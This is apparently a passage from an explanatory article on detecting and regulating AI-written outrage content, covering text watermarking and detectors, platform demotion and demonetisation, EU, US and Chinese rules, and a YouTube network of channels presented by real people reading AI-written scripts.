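A platform has to recognise undeclared AI text before it can label or remove it. One method is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer builds into the model's choice of words. In a simple version, software secretly splits the vocabulary in half before the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key to the splits can detect it by counting the favoured tokens.

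Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens. In a text of *n* tokens, the number of favoured tokens varies by chance with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The table uses an assumed rate of 65% favoured tokens for the watermarked model.

| Text | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens present | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 100 | 130 | 4.2 |
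| 200 tokens, half of them replaced | 100 | 115 | 2.1 |
| 30 tokens, unedited | 15 | 19.5 | 1.6 |

A platform that flagged texts with watermark scores at least four standard deviations above chance would wrongly flag about one human-written text in 30,000. It would usually catch the long unedited text and miss the other two. A typical angry comment is about as long as the shortest text in the table. Watermarking also helps only if the operator's model adds a watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computer can choose a model that doesn't.

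Other detectors look for stylistic patterns and need no watermark. They have improved a great deal since the unreliable early tool used in the Reddit study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the detector Pangram 4 to find participants who had written their answers with AI. It reportedly mislabels 0.0041% of human texts and 0.34% of AI texts. If a platform used it to check ten million human comments, it would wrongly flag about 410 at that error rate.

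The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 0.7% of participants who wrote fewer than 50 words and 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200. People who use a chatbot probably write more, which could explain the whole difference, but the detector may also miss AI use in short texts.

Another problem is that editing blurs what counts as AI text. A model may draft a post that a person then rewrites, or correct the grammar of one that a person wrote. Reading a script aloud removes any mark stored in the file. A platform can recover the words from automatic captions, but with transcription errors and without the original punctuation.

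Even a perfect detector would show only whether a model wrote the text. It would flag the letter about the night bus that the woman wrote with a chatbot, but not an equally angry made-up story that somebody typed by hand.

### Ranking and payment

Platforms can demote outraged posts without knowing whether AI wrote them, and the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that demotion can make readers a little less angry and hostile. No experiment on labels has produced comparable evidence about readers' feelings. But demotion requires a classifier, and its mistakes would hide some legitimate protest without readers knowing.

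An analysis cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms mostly responded to synthetic media by restricting its visibility rather than labelling it. The analysis used the moderation decisions that platforms report to the EU.

Cutting off advertising income affects the operator instead of the reader. Demotion could also make the average video unprofitable, but by a rough calculation it would have to cut views by about 54%. If Riddance's 622 transcripts cover most of the ghost creators' videos, each video averaged about 72,000 views. At the $3 per thousand views assumed earlier, a video that costs $100 breaks even at 33,333 views. If the $26 presenter were the only cost, the cut in views would have to be 88%.

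Ending the payments would make every video unprofitable at once, but viewers would benefit only once the operator stopped making them. An operator working for a government would carry on, and a business with other customers might too. According to TNW, Chan's company Virelox sells clients a service that creates accounts rapidly, although Chan denies having political clients.

Demoting videos and removing payments for them can both cost the platform money, because it sells the advertising around them. The cost of demotion may be small, since participants on X did not spend significantly less time there when they saw fewer hostile posts, though ten days may be too short to show a gradual loss of interest. Removing payments costs even less if the platform keeps showing advertisements on the same videos, but it would then earn money from material it had judged unfit to reward.

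### What the law covers

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers only systems that seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's summary of the 2026 amendment to the Act. A single infuriating article would be very unlikely to meet these conditions, especially if it were accurate.

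#### The EU's duty to disclose AI text

The Act's transparency rules are more relevant to ordinary political text. Since 2 August 2026, publishers must tell readers when AI has generated or altered a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Companies that make AI systems must also mark the systems' output in a way that software can read. The 2026 amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market.

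The European Commission's guidelines (2026) count politics and public services among matters of public interest, and state that a text can inform the public by communicating opinions as well as facts. An AI-written attack on a minister would therefore normally need a label. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July 2026, but they apply only after it formally adopts them in all EU languages.

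The duty does not apply if somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it. Under the guidelines, the review must include at least a fact check, and a spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. Readers must also be able to find out who is responsible.

This exception depends on editorial review and responsibility, not tone. A partisan newspaper could publish a furious AI-written article without a label if an editor had checked it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. A website that published hundreds of unchecked AI-written articles would have to label them all, even if their tone was calm. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small business. But an operator with a false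 name and no European address may be hard to fine, and people who post for purely personal reasons are exempt.

#### Platforms and political advertising in the EU

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. It suggests prominent labels for realistic fake images, audio and video, but not for text. The general duty to reduce risks is broader and could justify action against a network of misleading channels, whether a person or an AI wrote the scripts.

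The EU regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to identify political advertisements and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, they must also explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see this as a better model for persuasive AI than a label that names only the technology, because people learn who wants to influence them. The rules work only if someone acknowledges that the material is political advertising or a regulator can prove it.

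#### Disclosure and free speech in the United States

In the United States, the rules vary by state. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reports that, as a result, many such ads don't disclose their use of AI. State laws on AI in elections tend to cover deceptive images, audio and video, so they often don't apply to written attacks.

The First Amendment limits what states can do, because it protects angry political speech and much false speech. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule against making voters angry. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content about elections, finding that it probably violated the amendment. A requirement to name a sponsor is easier to defend than a ban, because it adds information without removing the message.

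#### China's campaign against negative emotions

In September 2025, China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign against content that maliciously incites negative emotions. The targets included posts that stir up hostility between groups and posts that are excessively pessimistic, such as claims that hard work is useless.

A campaign like this can reach rage bait that labels and advertising rules miss, including true stories selected to set one group against another. But it also lets officials decide which anger is malicious. For example, tenants' furious posts about an unsafe building incite negative emotions towards the landlord and the inspectors, but those emotions might get the building repaired. A government could use the same rule to remove the posts without fixing the building.

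Requiring malice does little to prevent this, since a text rarely proves its author's motive and the officials being criticized may be the ones who judge that motive. The objection is much weaker against rules on fake identities and hidden payment, which let real tenants say whatever they like.

### Which measures would have caught the ghost creators

Many of these rules depend on a synthetic face or voice, and the ghost creators' presenters were real people.

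| Measure | Would it have caught the network? |
|---|---|
| Labels for AI video and voices | Not the presenters, but possibly some of the images |
| Detection of AI text | Perhaps, from transcripts |
| EU ban on manipulation | Very unlikely |
| EU duty to disclose AI text | Doubtful for the speech, possible for written descriptions |
| Political advertising rules | Only with proof that the videos were political advertising |
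| Demotion of hostile posts | Partly, because of the titles |
| Loss of advertising income | Yes, once YouTube had identified the channels |
| Rules against spam and deceptive networks | Yes |

The EU's disclosure duty may not cover the ghost creators' videos. The Commission's guidelines define text as characters or numbers that people can read, but the audience only heard the script. The guidelines don't address a person reading AI text aloud. The videos also used real voices and faces, so an AI-written script alone would not make them deepfakes.

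TNW reports that AI had also generated the network's thumbnails, websites and portraits of its presenters. Under the guidelines, a realistic image of a person counts as a deepfake if it could mislead people about its authenticity, even if it doesn't show a specific person. EU law might therefore have required a label on a presenter's portrait but not on the speech. The law would have applied only to output that reached people in the EU, and at least one channel's audience was overwhelmingly American.

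YouTube's rules against spam and deceptive practices fitted the case better because they did not require proof that a model wrote the scripts, that the claims were false or that viewers became angry. The channels showed clear signs of coordination. They shared long passages of script and used the same ominous piano music, and presenters appeared on each other's channels without explanation. Chan had posted in April that he was running 106 YouTube accounts and wanted 300 by May.

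YouTube removed the 20 channels only after journalists published their findings, although Riddance had been following the network since June. It had also removed several other channels after Semafor's earlier story about AI-generated videos showing Democratic states collapsing. In both cases YouTube already had a suitable rule but either didn't detect the channels early enough or was unwilling to act.

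Searching for repeated scripts and shared music would find the next network more directly than searching for AI. This would become harder if operators used models to vary every script, but they would still have to pay presenters, manage accounts and collect money, all of which leave traces. YouTube's spam rules have also wrongly caught creators who don't show their faces but never used AI, according to TNW. Removing videos from one platform can also leave copies on others. Riddance found dozens of TikTok accounts reposting clips from the ghost creators' videos, and some of those accounts posted nothing else.
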